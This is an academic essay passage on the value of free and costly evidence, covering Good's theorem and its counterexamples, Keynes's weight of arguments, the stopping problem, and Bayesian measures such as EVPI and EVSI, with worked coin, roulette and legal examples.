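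Suppose the person must either take a bet that pays 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, or pay 0.50 to stay out. They follow Γ-maximin, a cautious rule that selects the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Before seeing the fair coin, they expect 0 from the bet and take it. After seeing it land either way, the bet's lowest expected utility is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so they pay the 0.50. They know in advance that seeing the coin would lead them to pay, so they prefer not to see it.

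This looks like a fault in the rule. After heads, the person worries that the second coin favours tails, and after tails they worry that it favours heads. These worries can't both be justified. For any one value of q, the bet's expected utility is 2q − 1 after heads and 1 − 2q after tails, and these average to 0.

Someone who dislikes unknown odds can reply that a bet on a match had known odds only while the fair coin was hidden. Once they see how it landed, the bet depends entirely on a coin whose bias they don't know. If it is reasonable to avoid betting on colours whose proportions are unknown in Ellsberg's urn, it may also be reasonable to avoid evidence that turns known odds into unknown ones.

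Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories for them. They find it compelling both that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence and that rational people can have imprecise beliefs. To ease the conflict, they favour theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to. Ye reports that they defend a rule on which a person may choose any undominated act. In the two-coin case, an act is dominated if every probability function in the set ranks the alternative above it. After the person sees the fair coin, some functions favour the bet and others favour paying, so the person may do either. Because they no longer have to pay the 0.50, the argument that they must refuse to look no longer applies. But the rule doesn't guarantee that looking will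 help them, so it gives a weaker result than the original theorem.

### Acts that are evidence about the world

The theorem also assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the person's act. Newcomb's problem challenges this assumption. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. An experimenter has already put the million in the opaque box if a psychological test predicted that the person would take only that box. Under evidential decision theory, the person evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on doing it. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is there, so they take only that box.

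Skyrms adds a free peek inside the opaque box and supposes that the test is just as accurate for people who get this offer. Anyone who peeks will take both boxes, because once they know what the opaque box holds, taking both gets them $1,000 more. Peeking is therefore evidence that the box is empty. If the test is 90% accurate and we measure utility in dollars, taking one box unseen has an expected value of $900,000. Peeking and then taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so an evidential decision theorist would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

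Causal decision theorists think this shows what is wrong with the evidential theory. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and looking can't remove it. Causal theorists take both boxes whether or not they look, so they have no reason to avoid the peek. Evidential decision theorists can answer that people who refuse the peek and take one box usually leave with a million, while people who look usually leave with $1,000. The case divides the two sides for the same reason Newcomb's original problem does, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who has already taken a side.

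Michael Nielsen (2024) identified the theories of this general kind in which the theorem still holds. In each theory, a person values an act using the probabilities they would have on the supposition that they do it, but the theories differ on how to suppose. In evidential theory, the person discards every possibility in which they don't do the act and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In imaging, they move the probability of each possibility to possibilities in which they do the act. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist who supposes that they take both boxes moves the probability of "one box, million present" to "both boxes, million present". The probability that the million is there stays the same whichever act they suppose.

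Pettigrew reports that the theorem holds for every decision problem and every finite partition if and only if the person supposes by imaging and learns by conditionalizing. That gives causal theories of this type an advantage, at least for anyone who already thinks free evidence should never be unwelcome.

Even causal theorists may refuse evidence when someone has predicted how they will choose. In a case from the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take without evidence about the contents, and has put $1 in that box. An onlooker then offers the person a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. The person is certain to get the dollar without the note, but can expect only $0.90 if they read and follow it. The usual calculation gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the dollar and so puts the value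 of choosing now at $0.50, even though the person knows that whichever box they choose without the note will be the right one. Nielsen's theorem uses the same value for choosing now, so it doesn't remove the problem.

Pruss (2026) extends Good's theorem to the act of running an experiment. He argues that a rational person who doesn't run the experiment will make the same choice, and expect the same utility, as if it had been run and they never saw the result. Good's theorem shows that seeing the result is at least as good as not seeing it, so running the experiment and learning the result is at least as good as not running it. Pruss explicitly sets aside cases like Newcomb's. His argument also assumes that the experiment doesn't change the payoffs, so it wouldn't cover Costello's match.

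### Evidence that leaves a person uncertain

Someone who conditionalizes becomes certain of what they learned. But a glimpse of the housemate's coat in a dark hallway may only make rain more or less probable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the glimpse changes the probability of rain, but not the probability of anything else given rain or given no rain, then the new probability of any claim X is

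new p(X) = p(X | rain) × new p(rain) + p(X | no rain) × new p(no rain)

Skyrms explains how Graves extended the theorem to this kind of updating. The person may be unable to describe what they will see, but they can list the sets of probabilities they might end up with. They will end up with exactly one set, so the possible results form a partition. Good's proof then works with "my probability of rain will be 1/6" in place of an ordinary finding.

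In the weather example, suppose the glimpse has a 1/3 chance of raising the probability of rain from 1/3 to 2/3, and a 2/3 chance of lowering it to 1/6. At 2/3, the person stays in and gets 8. At 1/6, sun and wind each have a probability of 5/12 and going out is worth (1/6 × 1) + (5/12 × 14) + (5/12 × 6) = 8.5, so the person goes out. The glimpse raises expected utility from 8 to (1/3 × 8) + (2/3 × 8.5), or about 8.33, so the glimpse is worth 1/3, a quarter of the value of a clear look.

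Like the argument from Ramsey's curve, Graves's extension works only if the person trusts their later probabilities. Suppose instead that poor light tends to make them overconfident, so they now give rain a probability of 0.3 on the supposition that they will later give it 1/6. Going out is then worth only 7.3 in the cases where they would do it, and looking lowers their expected utility from 8 to about 7.5. They should refuse to look unless they can correct for the overconfidence. Ye cites a related argument by Neth that free evidence can be unwelcome to anyone who isn't certain they will update rationally.

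Skyrms and Simon Huttegger have suggested treating the theorem as a test, under which a change of opinion counts as genuine learning only if the person would welcome it before any decision they might face. The test correctly excludes a blow to the head. Pettigrew thinks it is too strict, because it also excludes a glance at the unmarked dial, which provides true and informative evidence. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) instead represents uncertain evidence by likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It extends the theorem to updating on these ratios and argues that, under a fairly plausible assumption, such evidence also improves the expected accuracy of belief.

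### Other people who know that you looked

Learning can also change how other people behave. In the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, buyers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad may refuse to buy. Wheeler notes that one way to restore the market would be to make dealers as ignorant as their customers.

Wheeler gives an exact version from a textbook by Martin Osborne. Ann chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left, Middle or Right. There are two equally likely states. With one choice of numbers for Osborne's game, the payoffs in state 1 are as follows, with Ann's first:

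| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In state 2, the Middle and Right columns swap places. If neither player knows the state, Bob does best with Left. Left gives him 1 against Top and 2 against Bottom, while Middle and Right each average 0.75 against Top and 1.5 against Bottom. Ann expects him to play Left, so she plays Bottom, and they get 2 each.

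Now suppose Bob learns the state and Ann knows that he has. Bob will play Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, because this pays him more than Left whatever Ann does. Ann sees that Bottom would get her nothing, so she switches to Top. Bob gets 1.5, which is 0.5 less than if he had stayed ignorant.

Bob acts rationally and his evidence is perfectly accurate, but he loses because Ann responds to his having it. If he could learn the state without Ann knowing, she would still play Bottom and he would get 3. He can include Ann's response in an ordinary expected-utility calculation as a consequence of looking, so the example gives no reason to change his decision rule.

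## Keynes's case that thin evidence is a reason to look further

Outside cases like these, a person has good reason to accept evidence that takes no effort to get. Keynes was concerned with a more common situation, in which someone has little evidence and getting more takes effort. He thought having little evidence was often a reason to look further before acting, but he couldn't say how far to look. He opened chapter 6 of the *Treatise*, "The Weight of Arguments", by admitting that he was still unsure how much the subject mattered.

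### Keynes on evidence and conduct

Keynes started from two older maxims. Jacob Bernoulli held that anyone working out a probability should take into account all the information they have. In Keynes's example, a stranger could use Post Office statistics to estimate the probability that Keynes will forget to stamp a letter, but those figures mean little to Keynes, who knows his own habits. John Locke's maxim is more demanding because it requires us to gather more evidence. He thought that people who judge without informing themselves as fully as they can are to blame if they judge wrongly.

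In chapter 6, Keynes partly agrees with Locke. He says that when we know little but can learn more, doing so is often the act that will probably do the most good. But at some point more information is no longer worth the trouble, and Keynes sees "no evident principle" for finding that point and calls this "a very confusing problem".

Keynes returns to weight in chapter 26, as an objection to ranking acts by their expected value. He asks whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. He finds the question "highly perplexing", though he thinks that "the degree of completeness of the information" seems relevant to practical decisions. The two maxims don't settle the matter, because a person can use all the evidence they have, get all the evidence they can, and still know much less about one option because there is little to learn about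 it. Keynes leans towards the view that, other things being equal, we should choose the act with less risk and more complete knowledge of its results.

He even wrote down a formula that would have this effect. Let p be the probability of gaining some good, let q be 1 − p, and let w be the weight of the evidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the good is then multiplied by

c = 2pw / [(1 + q)(1 + w)]

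Suppose a bet on a coin toss pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. With p = 1/2, its ordinary expected value is 5. If w is 1, c is 1/3 and the bet is worth about 3.3. If w is only 1/5, c falls to 1/9 and the bet is worth about 1.1. Keynes offered the formula only as an illustration. He doubted that any more complicated function of the probability would solve the problem, and he had no way to measure w.

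Unlike the advice in chapter 6 to learn more before acting, the formula revises expected utility theory, because it would favour a tested coin over an untested one even for a single bet.

Keynes thought that even slight evidence gives us a genuine probability, and that we can act on it if no more evidence is available. The philosopher G. E. Moore had argued that we can't say an act is even probably right unless we have reason to think its distant effects won't outweigh its immediate ones. Keynes replied that if one of two acts does more good in the near future, and we can't tell their distant effects apart, it is probably the better act.

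### The argument for looking further

Keynes's argument from low weight to further inquiry can be set out as follows:

1. A person has to choose an act, and their probabilities for its results rest on little evidence.
2. They can get more relevant evidence before they choose.
3. Some of the possible findings would lead them to choose a different act.
4. The expected gain from choosing better is greater than the cost of getting the evidence, including any cost of delay.
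5. People should do whatever has the best expected results.
6. So the person should get more evidence before choosing.

Keynes states the first two premises and something close to the fifth. He leaves out the third, though it may be why he says only that learning more is "often" the best course. The fourth is the important gap, because Keynes knows that inquiry takes effort but gives no way to weigh that effort against what the inquiry might achieve.

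The untested coin shows why the argument needs both missing premises. One trial toss was worth 0.625 when the bet could lose 8, so a person should pay 0.5 for it but not 1. The toss was worth nothing when the bet couldn't lose, even though the weight of the evidence was the same. When the weight is low, there may be something useful to learn, but the person needs the third and fourth premises to decide whether to learn it.

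### The stopping problem

If people followed Locke strictly and added weight whenever possible, they would not have to compare the benefit of more evidence with the effort of gathering it, but they could never act. Another toss adds weight even after the first thousand, so a person could keep tossing and never place the bet.

Following the rule is also a mistake when delay does harm. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis can send a sample to a laboratory, but growing the bacteria may take days, and the patient could die in the meantime. The doctor should start antibiotics before the result arrives, even though the result would add weight. The rule also provides no way to divide limited time. An hour spent reading about one patient's illness leaves less time for the next patient's.

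So people need a reason to stop gathering evidence other than running out of it. Alberto Feduzi, in *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence*, argues that Keynes hesitated over the practical importance of weight because he lacked a rational principle for deciding when to stop.

### Amount of evidence or completeness of evidence

The stopping problem differs depending on which reading of weight is right. On the absolute reading, weight is the amount of relevant evidence. On Jochen Runde's relative reading, it is how much we know compared with how much we recognize that we don't know, so new evidence can lower it. Keynes's phrase "degree of completeness" in chapter 26 fits the relative reading, and Brekel argues that this reading deals best with I. J. Good's criticism of weight.

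Suppose an engineer has a list of ten checks to make before deciding whether a bridge is safe, and has finished six. If we assume every check counts equally, absolute weight is 6 and relative weight is 6/10. On the seventh check, the engineer finds that someone rebuilt part of the deck with undocumented steel, which adds ten more checks to the list. Absolute weight rises to 7, but relative weight falls to 7/20 because the engineer now knows of ten more things to find out.

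The absolute reading provides no natural place to stop, because there is no maximum amount of evidence. The engineer could set a target of seven checks, but it would be strange to stop just after finding the undocumented steel. On the relative reading, the natural place to stop is when everything on the list has been checked. This reading also explains why finding the steel is a reason to continue. But the list can keep growing, in which case the engineer never finishes it.

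Relative weight can also be high because the investigator thought of too few things to check. A careless engineer who can think of only five checks, and makes them all, has complete evidence by this standard after doing less work than the careful one. Weight on either reading also leaves out the stakes. An engineer might reasonably make fewer checks before closing a bridge for an afternoon than before declaring it safe for the next ten years.

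### Proposed answers to the stopping problem

Feduzi argues that in practice people often stop gathering evidence when they judge that their information is complete enough, and that this judgment depends on their own estimate of their relevant ignorance. This account is believable, and it fits both the engineer with the growing list and the careless engineer. But we can't use it to judge whether they stopped at the right time, and Feduzi concedes that it doesn't provide the rational principle Keynes wanted.

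The legal scholar Nance, in *Keynesian Weight and Decision Making* (2016), treats weight as a matter of being prepared to decide. He begins with what lawyers call naked statistical evidence. In a standard example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 499 have paid, and the organizer sues a spectator chosen at random. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 501/1,000, and a civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Yet most people think the organizer shouldn't win on that figure alone, when nobody has asked about a ticket stub or called the person at the gate.

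Nance thinks it is a mistake to treat weight as one ingredient in an overall judgment of how well the evidence supports a claim. In *The Burdens of Proof*, he argues more broadly that there are requirements on the total amount of evidence as well as on how far it favours one side. In the rodeo case, a court can accept the figure of 501/1,000 and still hold that it isn't ready to decide. Nance also says the preference for more weight is "excusable". For example, the organizer has a good excuse for not producing more evidence if the ticket stubs burned in a fire and the gatekeeper has died.

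This improves on Keynes's formula because nobody has to combine weight and probability into a single number. The person first asks whether they have enough evidence to decide, and then decides on the balance of that evidence. But they still need to know what counts as a good excuse for missing evidence. If the gatekeeper has moved abroad and would be expensive to bring back, the court has to compare the expense with the likely value of the testimony, a comparison Keynes's argument omits. Courts also have deadlines and rules about who must produce what, while a person deciding alone usually has neither.

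The philosopher Isaac Levi approached inquiry through the question of when someone is justified in accepting an answer. On his account, an answer is better the more probable it is and the more information it gives. These aims conflict, because the safest answer is often the one that rules out the least. Levi scores each possible answer with the formula

α × probability + (1 − α) × informational value

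where α represents how much the person cares about avoiding error.

Suppose a mechanic knows that an engine's fault is in the pump, the valve or the wiring. Let the informational value of an answer be the share of these possibilities that it rules out, and let α be 0.6. If the pump has a probability of 0.9, the answer "the pump" scores (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 2/3), or about 0.81. Leaving the question open is certain to avoid error but rules out nothing, so it scores 0.6. The mechanic can therefore accept that the fault is in the pump and stop looking. But if the probabilities are 0.4 for the pump, 0.35 for the valve and 0.25 for the wiring, "the pump" scores about 0.51 and "the pump or the valve" about 0.58. Both scores are below 0.6, so the question should stay open.

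Levi's account helps with the stopping problem because it ties the end of an inquiry to a particular question, and the same evidence can be enough for one question and useless for another. A thousand coin tosses with about five hundred heads settle, with a probability of more than 99% on any ordinary starting assumptions, that the coin's chance of heads is between 45% and 55%, but they can't settle how the next toss will land.

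But the result depends on α. If the mechanic lowers it to 0.5, "the pump or the valve" scores about 0.54 and leaving the question open scores 0.5, so the mechanic should now rule out the wiring on the same evidence. The formula also leaves out the cost of another test and of repairing the wrong part. The mechanic may have good reason to stop testing and replace a cheap pump before accepting any answer, or to keep testing an aircraft engine long after one answer has scored highest.

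### Confidence and investment

Keynes found a clearer use for weight in chapter 12 of *The General Theory*, which is about the long-term expectations behind investment. In a sentence quoted in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*, he says it would be foolish to "attach great weight to matters which are very uncertain". "Weight" here means importance, but he attached his footnote about evidential weight to this sentence.

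A company considering a copper mine has to estimate the price of copper many years ahead. Keynes thought that its willingness to invest depends on both its best forecast and its confidence in that forecast. If the evidence is thin, the company may lack the confidence to build, even though a better-informed company with the same forecast would. Keynes also thought that people in this position tend to rely on what they know about the present, which they feel surer of, even when it is less relevant to the distant future.

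In this setting, looking further often can't help much. Research today can't reveal what copper will cost in twenty years, and waiting to find out means giving up twenty years of mining. The company has to either decide while the evidential weight is low or keep its money in a form it can use later.

It is unclear whether Keynes's economics needs weight for this. Weatherson (2001), in *Keynes, Uncertainty and Interest Rates*, uses modern theories of probability to build an account of uncertainty that fits what Keynes said. He concludes that, if this account is right, uncertainty can't play the role that Keynes's arguments about interest rates give it. Those arguments may still succeed if they appeal to ordinary risk instead. A company might hold back from the mine simply because the price of copper varies a lot and a large loss would ruin it.

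### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them by conditionalization, can reply to Keynes that weight needs no separate role in decisions. Thin evidence matters because new findings could change a person's probabilities a great deal, and the value of information already reflects this. On this view, the person should keep looking as long as the benefit of some plan for further inquiry outweighs the time, effort and money it takes.

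This supplies the fourth premise, and with it a principle for stopping. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* describes a scientist who starts with a set of prior probabilities and incurs a fixed cost, c, for each observation. For each stopping procedure, the scientist adds the expected loss from their final beliefs to c times the expected number of observations. The best procedure has the lowest total, and a 1963 theorem by Chow and Robbins guarantees that it exists. Problems of this kind therefore have a stopping principle, although Keynes could find no evident one.

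Keynes would have objected that the scientist needs numbers which people often don't have. He thought that only some probabilities have numerical values, and that some pairs can't even be ranked. In 1937 he gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of what he meant by "uncertain", and said that roulette was not uncertain in this sense. Bayesians can reply that anyone who has to make a decision will act as if they had probabilities, so they may as well choose the numbers carefully.

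### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even if a person has numbers for every possibility they have considered, they may have left something out. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, argue that conventional decision theory deals only with possibilities that a person has imagined and regards as possible. A person can miss a real possibility because they considered it and wrongly ruled it out, or because it never occurred to them. Europeans wrongly ruled out black swans, which were a byword for the impossible until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.

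Their example of the second mistake is a gambler who knows only European roulette. A European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has an extra pocket marked 00. If this gambler sits down at an American wheel, 00 is a possible result that they haven't imagined.

Adding a bet shows how this affects the value of information. Suppose the gambler wins 36.5 units if the ball lands on 7 and loses 1 unit if it doesn't. The bet's expected value is (36.5 − 36)/37, or about 0.014 units, on a European wheel and (36.5 − 37)/38, or about −0.013 units, on an American one. Looking at the wheel would show the gambler whether to bet. But the gambler thinks that every roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so they calculate that looking is worth nothing and will refuse to pay even a tiny amount to do it.

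A gambler who knows about both wheels but is certain that this one is European will make the same mistake. Bayesians can easily prevent that by not giving a probability of zero to anything that could be true. For the gambler who has never heard of 00, they can add "something I haven't thought of" to the list of possibilities and give it a small probability. This helps a little, and a person who has often met surprises in some line of work has evidence about how large that probability should be. But to work out what further inquiry is worth, that person also needs to know how their acts would turn out if the unknown possibility were true and how probable each finding would then be, and it is hard to see where those numbers would come from.

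So the defenders of Keynes have found a real gap in the Bayesian reply, but weight doesn't fill it. The gambler doesn't recognize any ignorance about the wheel, so relative weight gives them no warning, and absolute weight measures only how much evidence they have about the possibilities they already know.

The evidence itself might help. If the gambler watches 200 spins of an American wheel before betting, there is a 99.5% chance that the ball will land on 00 at least once. They would discover a possibility they couldn't have included in any calculation beforehand. This is a reason to look somewhat further than the calculated value of information would justify on its own, especially in an unfamiliar field where a person has seen few cases. It doesn't determine how much further, since a gambler who has watched 200 spins without a surprise could always watch another 200.

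## Measuring weight by the value of further inquiry

Keynes had no unit for weight, but the value of information is measured in units of utility. We might therefore measure weight by the value of further inquiry. On this proposal, the more valuable further evidence would be, the less weight a probability has.

### Ramsey's "increase in weight"

The idea goes back to Ramsey, who labelled the expected gain from learning whether some claim K is true "Increase in weight". In his preamble to Ramsey's note, Sahlin also describes it as showing how large the increase in weight is. In Ramsey's set-up, where the person can adjust the act continuously, the gain is positive unless K is irrelevant. That fits Keynes's claim that relevant evidence always adds weight, and the size of the gain measures how much it adds.

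Halldén later took up part of the idea in philosophy. His *Weight of Evidence* connects weight with whether a probability would stay the same after further inquiry. He imagines a district attorney who has ordered an arrest but knows that twenty witnesses have yet to be questioned and that one of them may provide an alibi. Halldén finds the same concern in Keynes's remarks on when more information stops being worth the trouble. But a change in the probability may make no difference to what anyone should do.

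A chapter on legal proof with the same title, *Weight of Evidence*, defines weight by how fully the evidence in a dispute has been developed, and ties it to policy choices about how much accuracy matters in litigation. In economics, Frankel and Kamenica (2019), discussed in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), accept a measure of uncertainty as valid if it equals the loss from not knowing the state of the world in some decision problem. Like Ramsey, they start with a decision and ask how much is lost through ignorance, though they don't present this as a theory of Keynes's weight.

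### The two coins at even odds

Suppose a person may accept or decline a bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Heads has a probability of 1/2 for both the tested and the untested coin, so the bet is worth 0 on either.

For the untested coin, suppose the person starts with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior works like a record of one head and one tail, to which each real toss is added. The probability that the next toss lands heads is the share of heads in this record. If a trial toss lands heads, the probability rises to 2/3 and the bet is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it lands tails, the person declines the bet. The two results are equally likely, so one free toss is worth 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

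For the tested coin, let the prior be equivalent to 500 heads and 500 tails. One more head raises the probability to 501/1001, and the bet is then worth 1/1001. A free toss is therefore worth 1/2002. In general, if the record contains n heads and n tails, the next toss is worth

1/(4n + 2)

The longer the balanced record, the less another toss is worth, as the proposal requires.

We can also measure how much is left to gain altogether. Learning the untested coin's exact chance of heads would be worth 1/4. After one toss, whichever way it lands, learning the exact chance is worth only 1/12. The difference, 1/6, is what the toss was worth. On average, any free evidence about the coin reduces the value of learning its exact chance by Ramsey's gain. If we take weight to be high when little is left to gain, Ramsey's "increase in weight" is the average amount by which evidence reduces what is left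 to gain.

### Four objections

The value of inquiry depends on the stakes. If the bet wins or loses 1,000 units, a toss of the tested coin is worth 1,000/2,002, or about 0.5, which is three times what a toss of the untested coin was worth at the original stakes. If this value measured weight directly, the evidence about the tested coin would have less weight than the evidence about the untested one only because someone had more to win or lose.

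The value also depends on which experiments are available. Suppose the untested coin is locked away until the bet, but anyone may toss the tested coin. Nobody can learn more about the untested coin, so further inquiry into it is worth nothing, while a toss of the tested coin is still worth 1/2002. The proposal therefore gives greater weight to the untested coin.

Even without the glass case, different tests of the untested coin have different values. A toss is worth 1/6, but only 1/12 if the person hears the result from a friend who reports it wrongly one time in four. Learning in advance the result of the toss being bet on would be worth 1/2 for either coin. So if the unknown state is the result of the next toss, the loss from not knowing it can't distinguish the coins. The value of a test can measure something like weight only if the test reveals something about the coin's bias.

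Sometimes no available finding could change the decision. If the bet instead wins 1 or loses 9, the person should take it only if the probability of heads is above 9/10. One toss can raise that probability for the untested coin only to 2/3, so they will decline however it lands, and the toss is worth nothing. A toss of the tested coin is also worth nothing, so if weight is measured by the value of a single toss, the evidence about the two coins has equal weight. A longer run of heads could still change the decision about the untested coin.

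Even at these odds, a test that revealed a coin's exact chance of heads would be worth 1/20 for the untested coin and practically nothing for the tested one. If the test had only a 1% probability of revealing that chance, and otherwise gave no result, it would be worth 1/2,000 for the untested coin. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves a general result of this kind. If people get the experiment that is best for their decision, even a very small amount of information has value, unless the decision is trivial, as it is when a bet wins 1 on heads and loses nothing on tails. If they get the worst experiment with the same amount of information, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

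Finally, the value of inquiry can rise after surprising evidence. Return to the even bet and suppose the first toss of the untested coin lands heads. The probability of heads is now 2/3, and the next toss is worth nothing, because even a tail would only bring the probability back to 1/2, where taking the bet and declining it are equally good. If the next toss does land tails, another toss is then worth 1/10, and the value of learning the coin's exact chance of heads rises from 1/12 to 3/16. Keynes held that new evidence always increases weight, but the proposal implies that the tail reduced it.

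Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, argues, against Keynes, that new evidence can lower weight. He imagines someone about to draw a ticket from an urn of 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones. The probability of blue is 0.1. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. Peden thinks the weight has fallen because the relevant statistics have become vague. Following Henry Kyburg, he measures weight as 1 minus the width of the range of probabilities, which falls here from 1 to 0.2.

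The coin example is harder to explain this way. After a head and then a tail, the person has a longer record of the same kind, and none of it has become vague. The next toss has gained value only because the probability has returned to the point where the two acts tie.

### Weight for a particular decision

A defender of the proposal can accept these results and say that weight is always relative to a decision and a test. The evidence about the untested coin then has little weight for someone who can toss it before an even bet, but a lot for someone who gets one toss before a bet at 9 to 1. The legal chapter's view is similar, since a court may reasonably want a fuller record where accuracy matters more.

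This version keeps Keynes's practical point that people with little evidence often do best to get more. It also keeps his rule that a claim and its denial have equal weight, because any test of whether the coin will land heads also tests whether it will land tails. But it drops his claims that weight depends only on the evidence and the conclusion, and that new evidence always adds weight.

Measuring weight this way also makes it hard to compare between decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that all information is worth at least as much in one decision as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to facing the second together with some additional decision. Raising the stakes from 1 to 1,000 meets this condition, because it is like making the same bet a thousand times on a single toss. Neither the even bet nor the 9-to-1 bet meets it relative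 to the other. A toss of the untested coin has value only for the even bet, while evidence that will move the probability of heads from 0.9 to either 0.85 or 0.95 has value only for the 9-to-1 bet.

### Averaging over decisions

People often gather evidence before they know what decisions they will need it for. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) uses a 1989 theorem by M. J. Schervish to explain how to value a probability when those decisions are still unknown.

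When the better of two acts depends on whether a claim is true, the choice has a cutoff, the probability above which one act becomes better than the other. In Levinstein's example, Alice should take an umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5. The cutoff is 1/2 for the even bet and 9/10 for the 9-to-1 bet. If the cutoff is q, we can scale the losses so that the loss is q when Alice acts as if the claim were true and it is false, and 1 − q when she acts as if it were false and it is true. She can then average these losses over all the decisions she might face, giving more importance to those that are more likely or have higher stakes.

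Suppose every cutoff from 0 to 1 is equally important. A person whose probability is p then expects to lose p(1 − p)/2 through mistakes, which is 1/8 at p = 1/2. After one toss of the untested coin, p is either 2/3 or 1/3, and the expected loss is 1/9 either way. The toss is therefore worth 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72. A toss of the tested coin is worth only about one eight-millionth.

If we use the same mix of decisions for both coins, the stakes of a particular bet no longer affect their weight. The next toss also always has some value, because some decisions in the mix have a cutoff between the probabilities it might lead to, which are 1/3 and 2/3 for the untested coin. A head followed by a tail is no longer a problem either, since the value of the next toss falls from 1/72 to 1/144 after the head and then to 1/200 after the tail.

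A larger surprise can still raise the average value of another toss, which increases by about 43% if the untested coin lands heads nine times in a row and then tails. So weight doesn't always grow under this version, contrary to Keynes's claim. As with the version tied to one decision, the remaining gain from learning the coin's exact chance is only guaranteed to fall on average.

Averaging also does not separate weight from balance. If one record has 50 heads and 50 tails and another has 90 heads and 10 tails, counting the imaginary tosses in both, the next toss is worth only 36% as much with the lopsided record. That record would therefore have more weight, even though both records are the same length.

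Averaging doesn't supply a natural unit either. A toss of the untested coin is worth about 334 times as much as a toss of the tested one for the even bet, and about 111,000 times as much when averaged over all cutoffs. Both calculations put the coins in the same order, but the second ratio is about 330 times the first.

### Gains in accuracy

Another reply leaves decisions out and measures the expected gain in accuracy. By Oddie's theorem, this gain is positive whenever some possible finding would change the person's probabilities. If we apply the Brier score to the claim that the next toss will land heads, a free toss is worth 1/36 for the untested coin and about one four-millionth for the tested one. These figures are twice the averages above because, as Levinstein shows, giving every cutoff equal importance produces the Brier score up to a constant factor. The accuracy version therefore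 has the same difficulties with surprises and balance.

It does fit Keynes's view that a head and a tail are relevant even though they cancel out, because the person expects beforehand that both tosses will make their beliefs more accurate.

Other measures of accuracy can rank inquiries differently. Suppose one inquiry would settle whether a house will burn down, which has a probability of 1%. A second would move the probability of some other claim from 50% to 40% or 60%. By the Brier score, the second inquiry has the slightly larger expected gain, 0.0100 against 0.0099. By the logarithmic score, which penalises people by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, the first inquiry has nearly three times the expected gain of the second.

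Levinstein's account helps explain the difference, because the logarithmic score suits someone who expects important decisions with probability cutoffs near 0 or 1, such as whether to insure the house. Pettigrew also allows someone to prefer a small gain in accuracy about the fundamental nature of reality to a large gain about the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn. So even a measure of accuracy depends partly on what the person cares about.

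Averaging and accuracy don't help with the coin in the glass case, since nobody can gain anything from a test that isn't available. To compare its evidential weight with the other coin's, we have to ask what a toss would be worth if one were possible. That works for two coins, but there is no equally obvious standard test for comparing a coin with the price of copper in twenty years. Keynes could accept this limit because he thought we can compare weights only in some cases.

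### Whether the value of inquiry can replace weight

If weight is the value of further inquiry, low weight can't explain why someone should look further. The conclusion of "The evidence is thin, so it is worth getting more" would just restate the premise, so the claim is informative only if weight is something else.

The coins show how the two are related. Halldén quotes a remark by Peirce that a state of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. For a coin these can be p, the probability of heads, and N, the number of tosses in the record, including the imaginary ones. With every cutoff equally important, the next toss is worth

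p(1 − p) / [2(N + 1)²]

Here N represents weight, and it explains why a toss of the tested coin is worth so little. But the value of a toss also depends on p, and the formula for it would change with a different bet or test even if N stayed the same. The value of information therefore explains why weight matters, but it is not a measure of weight.

The Bayesian reply to Keynes is right that a person deciding whether to toss the coin again can use the value of information instead of weight. The toss's value of 1/6 already reflects how little evidence there is, so adding a bonus for low weight would count that twice.

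Weight is still useful when the people who gather the evidence are not the ones who will use it, or when they have to follow general rules about how much to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* treats the completeness of evidence as separate from its probative value and sufficiency. The legal chapter on weight attributes much of the confusion about the subject to a failure to distinguish formal adjudication from ordinary decisions under uncertainty. A laboratory that publishes its results has a similar reason to report how many trials it ran. It can't say what another trial would be worth to each reader, but readers who know the number can work that out for their own decisions.

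## Deciding when to stop when evidence has a cost

The Bayesian answer to Keynes's stopping problem is to compare what more evidence is worth with what it costs. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this comparison in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

### Perfect and sample information

The expected value of perfect information is how much a person's expected utility would rise if they could learn the true state of the world before choosing:

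EVPI = the sum, over all states s, of [P(s) × the highest utility available in s] − the highest expected utility available now

Most inquiries reveal less than this. The expected value of sample information uses the possible findings of a particular study in place of the states:

EVSI = the sum, over all findings x, of [P(x) × the highest expected utility available after x] − the highest expected utility available now

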